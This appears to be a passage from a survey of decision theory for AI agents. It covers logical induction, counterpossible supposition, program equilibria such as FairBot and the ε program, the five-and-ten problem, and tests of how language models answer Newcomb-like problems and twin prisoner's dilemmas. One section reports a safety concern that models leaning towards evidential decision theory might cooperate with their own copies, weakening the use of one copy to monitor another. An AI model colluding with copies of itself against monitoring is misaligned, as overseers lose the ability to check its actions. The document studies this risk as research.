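The logician and philosopher Haim Gaifman came closer to that question in a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources. He described a way to assign probabilities to statements of arithmetic, where the probabilities have to be consistent with each other only as far as the reasoner's limited deductions can establish. Forty years earlier, he had defined coherence for probabilities over all the sentences of a logical language, and Garrabrant and colleagues use that definition.

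Computer scientists were working on the problem too. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, turned a list of desired properties for such probabilities into technical requirements and proved that some assignment of probabilities meets them all. Will Sawin and Abram Demski later showed that no program can even approximate that assignment.

### How logical induction works

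Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted in a good method for reasoning under logical uncertainty, and traced most of them to earlier philosophers, logicians and statisticians. They designed their own method to have two of these properties: a computer can carry it out, and no practical betting strategy can exploit it. They then proved that ten of the others follow from these two.

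"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10%. The market sets new prices every day and must buy and sell at them. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover publishes its results. By day n, it might have published every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

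The traders are computer programs. On day n, a trader places buy and sell orders based on the prices up to and including that day's. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Traders often hold shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. To value these holdings, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent, by simple logic, with the theorems published so far. Let Tᵢ stand for a trader's orders on day i and W for one of these labellings. The trader's net worth after day n is then

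W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

A trader exploits the market if these values, across every day and every labelling still open on that day, have a lower limit but no upper limit. Such a trader never risks more than a fixed sum, but its possible gains have no limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

Suppose a market keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader has risked at most 50 cents for each day until then. After that, it makes a guaranteed profit of 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market. The market can prevent this only by raising the price.

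A trader can also profit without knowing what a sentence means. Suppose "A or B" is provable, but neither A nor B is. The trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the theorem-prover publishes "A or B", every remaining labelling makes at least one of them true, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can go on making this profit forever.

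Traders respond to prices and the market sets prices in response to traders, which can create a paradox. For example, a sentence might state that its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders will buy it at any price below 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, because it is then false, so no price stops the trading. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then do neither at some price in between.

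Their algorithm goes through a list of all the efficient traders, runs each with a range of budgets, and combines them into one big trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. Every day it searches for prices at which the big trader can make almost no money. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the big trader could too, so none of them can.

Most of the proofs then describe a trader that would get rich if the market lacked some desirable property. For example, if the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high and make 20 cents each time. Prices therefore settle, and in the limit they obey the axioms of probability.

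More strikingly, prices can become accurate before any proof arrives. Imagine a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. Confirming it for a particular input requires running the program, which may take a very long time. But a trader can notice the pattern and buy shares in each new case. The market's price on day n for the nth case therefore approaches $1 as n grows, even if confirmation comes much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to begin trusting the rest.

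The digits of pi work similarly. Take a series of claims that various digits are 7s, where each digit is too remote for any efficient trader to predict. If about a tenth of the claims are true, with no pattern a trader could use, the price of each new claim in a good market approaches 10 cents, which corresponds to the probability of 1/10 that the axioms forbid. If prices stayed at 8 cents, a trader could buy every share and make an average of about 2 cents on each.

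The algorithm is too slow to use in practice, and Garrabrant and colleagues, who call its running time "abysmal", do not intend it for use. Their guarantees also concern the long run. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so the theory does not fix a probability for the 10^100th digit on any given day. No program can calculate how long any given theorem's price will take to come within a given distance of $1. If one could, a program could find out whether any sentence has a proof by waiting that long and checking the price, which no program can do in general.

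Savage's request also remains unmet. The algorithm doesn't identify which questions are worth thinking about, so a person making a choice can't direct it to the facts her choice depends on. Garrabrant and colleagues hope it will be useful as Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction has been. No computer can run Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but its basic idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in statistics and machine learning.

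### What was new, and who has used it

Garrabrant and colleagues describe Hacking's approach as similar in spirit to theirs but ultimately unsatisfactory. They took the idea of limiting the bookmaker's computing time partly from Scott Aaronson, who argued in 2013 that philosophers should care about computational complexity. Their main addition was a single condition that a program can meet and from which many results follow.

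Garber considered an idea similar to the one Garrabrant and colleagues started from, that a rational person might treat coherence as a goal she approaches as she learns more logic. He rejected it, partly because the theorems of probability would then apply only at the end of inquiry, and little could be said about her beliefs before that. Logical inductors are fully coherent only in the limit, but Garrabrant and colleagues proved much about the probabilities these assign along the way. Garber's objection still partly holds, because those results don't show how soon the probabilities become reasonable.

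In 1964 Gaifman proposed that someone who checks more and more cases of a true generalisation should approach certainty in it. No program can do this and also become coherent in the limit. Hutter and his colleagues met Gaifman's requirement with a method that is not computable, while the method of Garrabrant and colleagues is computable but does not meet the requirement.

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, also uses a market model for mathematical uncertainty. MacFie uses probability and the theory of algorithms to model fair bets on unproved statements, and discusses arbitrage by traders with limited computing power. MacFie then applies the model to "semi-rigorous proofs", the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's name for arguments that make a claim very likely without fully establishing it, and concludes that such proofs would be partly subjective.

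Philosophers have continued to write about logical omniscience, but mostly following Hacking's approach. In 2018, for instance, Robbie Williams proposed replacing the possibilities that logic allows with those that a particular person leaves open. Others still maintain that an ideally rational person would be logically omniscient, whatever we expect of ordinary people. Neither side needs an algorithm, and logical induction seems to have had little effect on their debate.

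Philosophers had studied the question, but their answers did not make the later work redundant. Hacking and Garber explained why it can be rational to be unsure about mathematics. Someone designing a reasoning program also needs to know how its probabilities should change as it calculates. Logical induction was a large advance on this problem, though so far only in theory.

### Supposing that an algorithm does something else

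Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to the possible results of a calculation that a reasoner hasn't finished. Functional decision theory (FDT) also requires counterpossible supposition, in which an agent considers what else would be different if her algorithm gave an output that it does not give.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains the problem that a good model of such supposition would have to solve. Mathematicians often refute a claim by supposing it and deriving a contradiction, as when they prove that there is no largest prime. But anything follows from a contradiction. An FDT agent who reasoned this way would conclude that if her algorithm recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, would contain a million dollars, and would contain a round square.

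People can be more selective than this. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine asking a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. She would have mentioned certain unusual elliptic curves. After the theorem was proved, she could have answered that 1 = 2, which also follows logically if the theorem is false, but the first answer still seems better. The example suggests that there are good and bad answers to such questions, but it gives no rule for telling them apart.

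Schwarz also doubts that the agent's beliefs would still be coherent probabilities under the supposition. She presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic while she imagines two-boxing. But basic arithmetic implies that her algorithm outputs "one-box", so she would be certain of some facts and also certain that one of their consequences is false. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow a theorem from James Joyce that derives the rule of maximising expected value from simpler conditions on preference and belief. Joyce's theorem assumes that supposing something leaves the agent's probabilities coherent, so Schwarz thinks they can't use it as it stands. Someone who already accepts logical uncertainty may not mind some incoherence, but would need a new theorem to justify the rule.

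It is also unclear what the agent should hold fixed when it imagines a function having a different output. When people imagine that a particular event had gone differently, they can use its time and place to form a reasonable idea of what else would have changed. A function has no time or place, so it is unclear, for example, whether 6288 + 1049 would be 7338 if 6288 + 1048 were 7337 instead of 7336.

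The same difficulty affects choices. Suppose an agent's algorithm one-boxes both in the original Newcomb's problem and when the boxes are transparent. She now supposes that it two-boxes in the original. If she also imagines it two-boxing with transparent boxes, she will count the million she would lose in that case as a reason to one-box in the original. FDT would then recommend an act in one problem partly because of what happens in another, and Schwarz could find nothing in the theory that determines whether it should.

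Schwarz suggested that she instead suppose she is the kind of agent who two-boxes, but this is less helpful to a program that is certain of its own source code.

Philosophers debated impossible suppositions well before FDT. On the standard account, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so every statement that begins "if A were true" is trivially true. An FDT agent who reasoned this way would learn nothing from comparing her options.

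Many philosophers reject that result. In a well-known example, Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which mathematicians later proved impossible. It seems true that if he had secretly succeeded, sick children on another continent would not have cared, and false that they would have been cured. One popular solution adds impossible worlds to the possible ones, so that Hobbes succeeds in some worlds, and in the one most similar to ours the children are still sick. Philosophers disagree about how to describe impossible worlds and compare them with ours.

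That disagreement matters for FDT. In one impossible world, both the agent's algorithm and the predictor's model of it output "two-box". In another, only the agent's own copy does. FDT's recommendation to one-box depends on treating the first world as more similar to the actual one. A philosopher can judge such cases one at a time by intuition, but a program needs a method for ranking the worlds by similarity.

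Garrabrant and colleagues had some hope that logical induction would provide one. Until a proof of Fermat's last theorem appears, a logical inductor has to allow for the theorem being false, so it can work out how probable other claims would be in that case:

P(B ∣ A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Here A is the claim that the theorem is false. After the proof, P(A) shrinks towards zero, and nothing guarantees that the ratio stays reasonable. A program would have this problem once it became nearly certain what it was going to do. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that they had not yet found anything satisfactory to say about a logical inductor's beliefs in such cases.

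Even a reliable ratio would not be enough for FDT, because conditional probabilities describe what an agent would learn if A turned out to be true. An agent who relied on conditional probabilities in the termite case would pay, as an EDT agent does. An FDT agent has to suppose that her algorithm pays without treating this as evidence about the house, and neither philosophers nor safety researchers have an accepted general method for doing so.

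## Agents that are programs: copies, self-reference and readable source code

A program may be unable to compute its own output before it finishes running, but anyone with its source code can read, copy or run the program first. In the 1980s, economists and computer scientists began to study how this affects strategic choices, long before anyone funded decision theory research for safety reasons.

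Their test case was the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below are again 3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for her partner. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which tests language models in games between programs, calls these payoffs traditional.

### Programs that read each other

In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard (1988) replaced the two players with computer programs to avoid arguments about free will. Each program receives the other's text before it moves, an idea he took from the economist Ken Binmore. A program could use this text to simulate its opponent and predict its move, but if both programs do this, neither simulation ever finishes.

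Howard's solution was a program called MIRROR, which cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. It isn't obvious that such a program can exist, because a complete copy of the program inside itself would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard's program instead contains a single quoted passage and checks that the opponent's text consists of that passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks, as its own text does. He published a working version in BASIC.

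Howard then imagined a tournament between five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, in which each program plays the other nine once. His payoff for mutual cooperation was 2, so each MIRROR gets 2 points from each of the four other copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. Each defector gets 9. He also described a slow program playing a fast one that has time to work out the slow program's move and then copies it. The slow program faces a form of Newcomb's problem, and Howard concluded that it does best to cooperate.

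While his paper was at the printer, Howard learned that the economist R. Preston McAfee had found the same result in 1984. Tennenholtz reached it again in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), while thinking about software that bids for people in online auctions. He defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player can do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Two copies of MIRROR are an example, because if one player submits any other program, the remaining copy defects and she gets at most 1 instead of 3.

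Tennenholtz also proved that a program equilibrium can produce almost any outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could secure while the others punished her as hard as they could. The players all submit the same program, which plays its part in the outcome if the texts match and punishes anyone whose text differs. Readable source code can therefore stabilize unequal outcomes as well as mutual cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the worst punishment leaves a player with 1, there is an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. The first player averages 1.8 and the second 3.8, but the first can't gain by switching programs, because any other program would earn her at most 1.

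Academics continued this work without AI-safety funding. Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) extended the model beyond Tennenholtz's simple, loop-free programs and reduced players' payoffs according to how long their programs ran. Philosophers had also contributed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gauthier considered players whose intentions are visible to others, and Peter Danielson designed programs that could read and run one another. Danielson's "reciprocal cooperation" cooperates only with opponents that would cooperate if it did and defect if it didn't. A simple version would loop forever when it met a copy of itself, but Danielson built an approximation that cooperates with its copies and takes advantage of programs that always cooperate.

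These researchers did not always know of each other. In a podcast interview, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld counted about three reinventions since 1984.

### Cooperation by proof

Howard himself noticed that two independently written versions of MIRROR defect against each other if one contains an extra space. In April 2013, researchers at a MIRI workshop in Berkeley looked for programs that would cooperate more widely without letting anyone exploit them.

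FairBot, the simplest program in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the rules of proof are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It is harder to see what happens when FairBot meets a copy of itself. Each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be a system of proof that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let φ be any statement that S can express:

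If S proves "if S proves φ, then φ is true", then S proves φ.

Let φ be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the copy cooperates, and the two programs are the same. S can therefore prove, from the code alone, that if φ has a proof then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, φ has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft.

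The result depends on the order in which the program checks its options. A program that searched for a proof that its opponent defects, and defected if it found one, would defect against its copy by the same reasoning.

FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some that use different proof systems. However, it cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, even though it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues defend taking the 5 with a joke about a cold virus. The virus could have mutated into something that put its host in hospital, but it didn't, and nobody thinks the host should reward it by infecting her friends.

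Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. The second proof needs slightly stronger assumptions than the first. To prove that FairBot defects against a program that always defects, PrudentBot has to rule out a proof in arithmetic of the false claim that this program cooperates. That requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic can't prove about itself.

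Barasz and colleagues also showed why PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program. If a program of this type looks only at proofs about how its opponent treats it, it can't distinguish FairBot from an unconditional cooperator, so it can't cooperate with the first and exploit the second. No program is best against all opponents, since someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except the supposed best one.

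A real computer can't search through every proof. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that check only proofs up to a fixed length. Two such FairBots still cooperate if both limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out another obstacle for modern AI systems, which is that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do.

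### Simulating the opponent

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) returned to the method that Howard had given up, in which a program simulates its opponent. To prevent the endless loop, his program cooperates outright with a small probability, ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent acts against it and copies that action. This resembles tit for tat, a well-known strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

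Suppose ε = 0.05 and the program meets a copy of itself. The first program has a 95% chance of simulating the second, which in turn has a 95% chance of simulating the first, and so on. Each level has a 5% chance of being the last, so the simulation ends after 1/0.05 = 20 levels on average, counting the original program as the first. Fewer than 1% of runs go beyond 100 levels. The program at the last level cooperates without simulating its opponent, and each program above it copies the move of the program it simulated. Both players therefore always cooperate and get 3 each.

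An opponent that always defects gets 5 when Oesterheld's program cooperates outright and 1 when it simulates first:

0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.20

A player might still hope to gain by defecting occasionally. If her program cooperates with probability q, and can't tell a simulation from the real game, it earns an average of

1.20 + 2.75q − 0.95q²

This rises steadily from 1.20 when q is 0 to 3 when q is 1, so she does best to cooperate every time. Two copies of Oesterheld's program therefore form a program equilibrium. With these payoffs, this holds for any ε up to one third.

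The table shows the average payoff to each program, followed by the payoff to its opponent.

| Opponent | MIRROR | FairBot | PrudentBot | ε program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Copy with an extra space | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Always cooperates | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Always defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.95, 1.20 |

The ε program loses a little to defectors, but it only has to run its opponent, not prove anything about it. Oesterheld showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that it also achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot, which is proof-based. The reason is easiest to see with a simpler proof-based program, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The ε program either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move, so the statement is true either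 way and easy to prove.

Filan objected that two ε programs waste time going back and forth, especially when ε is small. Oesterheld agreed but suggested that a good compiler could detect the pattern and skip to the result.

Games with three or more players pose a more serious problem, because the number of simulations can grow without limit. If each program simulates both of the others 95% of the time, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to decide in advance how many levels to run, then passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates, so they stop sooner. With a shared list, these programs can reach nearly every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

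Without a shared source of randomness, no program that relies on simulation can always sustain cooperation. Two players may need to act together to punish a third who defects occasionally, but each runs its own simulations, so one may detect the defection and punish it while the other detects none.

Oesterheld told Filan in an earlier interview that he studies cooperation between AI systems mostly because of risks to humanity's survival. Yet his 2018 paper appeared in *Theory and Decision*, the journal that had published Howard's thirty years before. Oesterheld doubts that players will usually see an opponent's full source code, so the next step may be to relax the assumption that they do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers both full and partial transparency.

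### The five-and-ten problem

Someone who submits a program to one of these games asks, from outside the game, which program would do best. The program itself may have to reason about what would follow from each of its possible outputs, including those it will never give. MIRROR avoids this difficulty because it only compares two texts, without considering its options.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain the difficulty in *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of research at MIRI. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, unlike someone playing a video game, who stands outside the game's world. In their five-and-ten problem, such an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it knows its own source code and the code of its small world. The agent searches for proofs of statements of this form:

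"If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y."

If the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, the agent takes the $5, even though the design looks sensible.

1. Let φ be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".
2. Suppose that φ has a proof and the agent finds it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
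3. It then gets $5, so the first half of φ is true. The second half is also true, because in ordinary logic any statement of the form "if A, then B" is true when A is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. So if φ has a proof, φ is true. The agent's system of proof can establish this from the source code.
5. By Löb's theorem, φ has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent never believes anything false. It takes the $5 because of a proof about the $10, and that proof is correct only because the agent takes the $5. The theorem that lets two FairBots cooperate here leads a single agent to take $5 less than it could have.

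Part of the difficulty is familiar to philosophers, who have long known that the "if" of ordinary logic is a poor guide to what would happen if someone acted differently. The rest is the problem of counterpossible supposition, which arises again in a case with only two options and no predictor.

### Predicting one's own choice

Philosophers had argued for decades about a closely related question, whether a person can predict her own choice while she is still making it. Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, held that "deliberation crowds out prediction". In his view, if someone is certain she won't take the $10, taking it is no longer one of her options. He went further and denied that she can assign any probabilities to her options at all, a view Spohn had also defended in 1977.

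One of their arguments concerns betting. Philosophers often measure how probable someone thinks an event is by the price she would pay for a bet on it, but she controls whether she wins a bet on her own choice. Suppose she can take $5 or $10, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if she takes the $5. The ticket is worthless to her, since she would still rather have the $10. If the ticket pays $20, she can take the $5 and collect $25, so it is worth up to $15 to her. Dividing each price by the payout gives a probability of 0 for the first ticket and 0.75 for the second, but the prices depend on what she stands to gain from each choice, not on how likely she thinks she is to make it.

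Wlodek Rabinowicz examined these arguments in 2002 and concluded that deliberation need not rule out self-prediction. The betting argument does seem too weak to support Levi's conclusion, because a bet that changes what someone will do is a bad way to measure her expectations, but she may still have them.

Haim Gaifman approached the question through self-reference. In one of his puzzles, a person may take an empty box or a box with some money in it, and she receives a large bonus if her choice is irrational. Taking the empty box looks irrational, so it should earn the bonus. But if it earns the bonus, it is the rational choice, so it doesn't earn the bonus. In a 1999 paper, Gaifman compared such cases to paradoxes like "this sentence is false" and defended a principle of acyclicity, under which the reasons for a choice must not loop back to the choice itself.

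The five-and-ten agent violates Gaifman's rule because its reason for taking the $5 depends on its taking the $5, and it violates Levi's because it has in effect proved that it won't take the $10. A philosopher can respond that the agent isn't really deliberating, but a developer can't prevent the proof by adopting a principle about deliberation, because the proof follows from the code.

In 2011 Slepnev described a possible repair that LessWrong writers call "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first searches for a proof that it won't take a particular bill, and if it finds such a proof, it takes that bill. The world's code shows that taking the $10 brings $10. If there were also a proof that taking the $10 brings $0, the agent could combine the two to prove that it won't take the $10. It would then take the $10, so its proof system would have proved something false. If the system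 is sound and the first search goes far enough, there can't be a proof that taking the $10 brings $0.

The rule amounts to Levi's principle in code, since it stops the agent from ruling out an option before choosing. The philosophers had therefore identified the right kind of restriction, though they had no reason to ask how a program could obey it. The repair suits only agents that can prove what each option will bring about, and few agents outside mathematical examples could do that.

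### Agents that model themselves

Some recent work uses probabilities instead of proofs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from a research team at Google, describes an agent that assigns probabilities to whole "universes" that include the agent itself. The agent predicts its own actions along with everything else, which Levi said a deliberator could not do. When it considers an action, it treats that action as evidence about which universe it is in.

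Suppose the agent is about to play a prisoner's dilemma with a similar agent. It assigns a probability of 0.4 to both cooperating, 0.4 to both defecting, and 0.1 to each mixed outcome. If it cooperates, there is a 0.4/0.5 = 80% chance that the other does too. If it defects, that chance is 20%.

- cooperate: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4
- defect: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8

So it cooperates, as an EDT agent would. A CDT agent with the same beliefs would use a 50% chance in both calculations and defect, because it would expect 3 from defecting and 1.5 from cooperating.

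An agent can expect others to be somewhat similar to it without reading their code. Meulemans and colleagues show that a preference for simple hypotheses is enough, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. They also define new kinds of equilibrium for such agents, inspired partly by Spohn's dependency equilibria, and prove that the agents approach one of these equilibria if the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses.

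That condition is hard to meet, because the true universe contains other agents that are just as complicated and make their own predictions. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Benja Fallenstein and others had described in 2015. The oracle answers questions about programs, including programs that use it, and answers at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. Fallenstein worked at MIRI, so this is a clear case of safety research on self-reference being used at a large AI company.

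The old dispute between EDT and CDT also arises in this setting. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), which also uses reflective oracles, notes that one way of defining a self-predicting agent's expected rewards would make the agent follow CDT instead of EDT for one step. Self-prediction also leaves part of the five-and-ten problem unsolved, because conditional probabilities don't help an agent evaluate an option it is certain it won't take.

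Infra-Bayesianism, which also came out of safety research, drops the assumption that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to assign a probability to every question. It compares policies by the worst average result each could have under its hypotheses, and picks the best. If one policy yields 4 on average under one hypothesis and 1 under another, while a second policy yields 2 under both, the agent picks the second.

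Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind with funding from a safety research programme, and describe it in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent picks the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. After learning which of several events happened, it keeps a record of what the others would have been worth, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent discards them. The record is meant to keep the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan, as in updateless decision theory. So far the agent handles only simple problems with a fixed, finite set of outcomes.

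Aryal and colleagues cite Levi's 1980 work on sets of probabilities as an earlier approach to the same kind of uncertainty. They also describe a 2021 result by James Bell and others about ordinary learning systems that estimate the value of each action. When rewards depend on predictions of such a system's behaviour, it can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, which still look best to an agent that expects to follow them but may not earn the most reward. Philosophers had developed the idea of ratifiability for human choosers, and the 2021 result uses it to describe what a machine learns.

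### Anticipated, extended or new

| Idea | Earlier academic work | What safety-motivated researchers added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with an exact copy | McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz | Very little | Anticipated |
| Cooperating by proof | Danielson's programs; Löb's theorem | Cooperation between programs with different texts, and limits on what such programs can do | Extended |
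| The ε program | Tit for tat; Howard's endless loop | A simulation that ends, and a version for more than two players | New |
| The five-and-ten problem | Levi, Spohn and Gaifman on self-prediction | A proof that leads an agent to the worse option, and a partial repair | New |
| Agents that predict themselves | Spohn's equilibria; mathematical theories of learning | Reflective oracles | Extended |
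| Infra-Bayesian agents | Levi and others on sets of probabilities | A way of updating that keeps to the original plan, and a first working agent | Extended |

An idea can be new even if someone else would have found it. The ε program is short enough to explain in two sentences, and a game theorist who had read Howard might well have written it. But the five-and-ten problem would hardly occur to anyone who wasn't trying to design an agent that reasons about its own code.

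Most of the earlier work on programs with readable source code came from economists and computer scientists, so academic philosophy alone doesn't make this part of the research redundant. But a funder who searched only philosophy journals would overestimate how original it is. Funding doesn't clearly separate AI-safety research from academic research either, since the US National Science Foundation partly supported one of the researchers who wrote the FairBot paper while he was working on it.

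The safety researchers' additions are also further from practical use than the word "program" suggests. Barasz and colleagues wrote that their theorems show only that a more advanced approach to decision theory is possible, not that it is practical. Today's AI agents don't search for proofs about themselves, and their developers rarely publish everything that determines what they do. The ε program is closest to practical use, because a system that can run a copy of its opponent doesn't need to understand how the opponent works.

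## How existing AI models reason about Newcomb-like problems

Language models are the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can give them Newcomb's problem thousands of times, read their written reasoning, retrain them and ask again. Before these models existed, decision theorists could argue about how an artificial agent should choose but had no general-purpose artificial reasoner to test.

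### A test built from philosophers' puzzles

In 2024 Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and others published a dataset of questions, now called DTBench, about problems like Newcomb's. Its capability questions, such as what CDT would recommend in a given scenario, have answers that decision theorists of every camp accept. Its attitude questions ask what the model itself would do, or which theory it agrees with, in cases where the theories disagree. For 130 of the attitude questions, researchers can score the model's answer as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither.

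The main result in 2024 was that models with higher capability scores more often gave EDT's answers to the attitude questions. A model's overall capability still helped to predict its choice in a scenario after the researchers controlled for how well it understood that scenario. This is evidence against the explanation that all models lean equally towards EDT and the more capable ones are just better at working out what it recommends.

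Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports that the company's recent models show the same correlation between capability and agreement with evidential decision theory (EDT) as the models of 2024. Agreement with EDT also rose when Anthropic let a model reason for longer. The dataset's makers have since reported a correlation of about 0.8 across all the models they tested, 0.97 among Anthropic's and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Among Anthropic's flagship models, agreement with EDT correlates as closely with release date as with capability, so the cause could be something else that changed over time, such as the training text.

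Anthropic gives a safety reason for measuring this. Models that lean towards EDT might cooperate with their own copies without communicating, which could make it riskier to use one copy to monitor another. The same tendency might make it easier for other agents to cooperate with them. But Anthropic doesn't publish the measurement for every model. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has no section on decision theory, and neither does the September card for Claude Fable 5.1.

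### EDT or FDT

A high EDT score doesn't show that a model follows EDT, because FDT gives the same answer to almost every question in the dataset. Yudkowsky made this point about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, in remarks included in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on its system card. He suspected that the trend was towards some other pattern of choices, which a test designed to separate EDT from CDT would measure poorly. Opus 4.7 also answered no when asked directly whether it endorsed EDT.

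Emery Cooper then reviewed the 17 questions on which Opus 4.7's answers did not fully match EDT, excluding questions that also test something else. Cooper judged that FDT agreed with EDT on 13 and disagreed on three, and found the last one unclear. So most of the model's departures from EDT were also departures from FDT, which is evidence against it consistently following FDT.

There is better evidence that Mythos 5 follows FDT. Anthropic found 102 transcripts in which the model explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT gave the same answer and CDT gave a different one, and it always chose that shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT gave the same answer as CDT but not EDT, and it chose FDT's answer ten times, which an agent that simply followed EDT would not have done. But Anthropic had no expert labels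 for what FDT recommends, so these counts rely on the model's own reading of the theory.

Newer models also say they prefer FDT when asked directly. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note on LessWrong, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT 100 times out of 100.

### Telling models how similar they are

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, studied models' choices instead of their opinions. They had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. At first they didn't say what the number was based on. They collected ten answers from each model at each level.

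| Model | Similarity not mentioned | As the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Defects | Goes from always defecting to always cooperating, which it first does at a score between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects | Defects at every score |
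| GPT-4o | Mixes the two | Mixes the two, with cooperation rising slowly |

Each level had ten answers, and Claude cooperated in only seven at its peak, so the exact shape of its curve is uncertain. Six models changed from always defecting to always cooperating, which chance can't plausibly explain.

Another language model checked the models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Self-interest was important throughout and concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent, so the models that cooperated did not seem to be acting out of kindness. The argument that similar reasoners will choose alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's move as something it could not influence, as a CDT agent would, and so defected even at a score of 100%.

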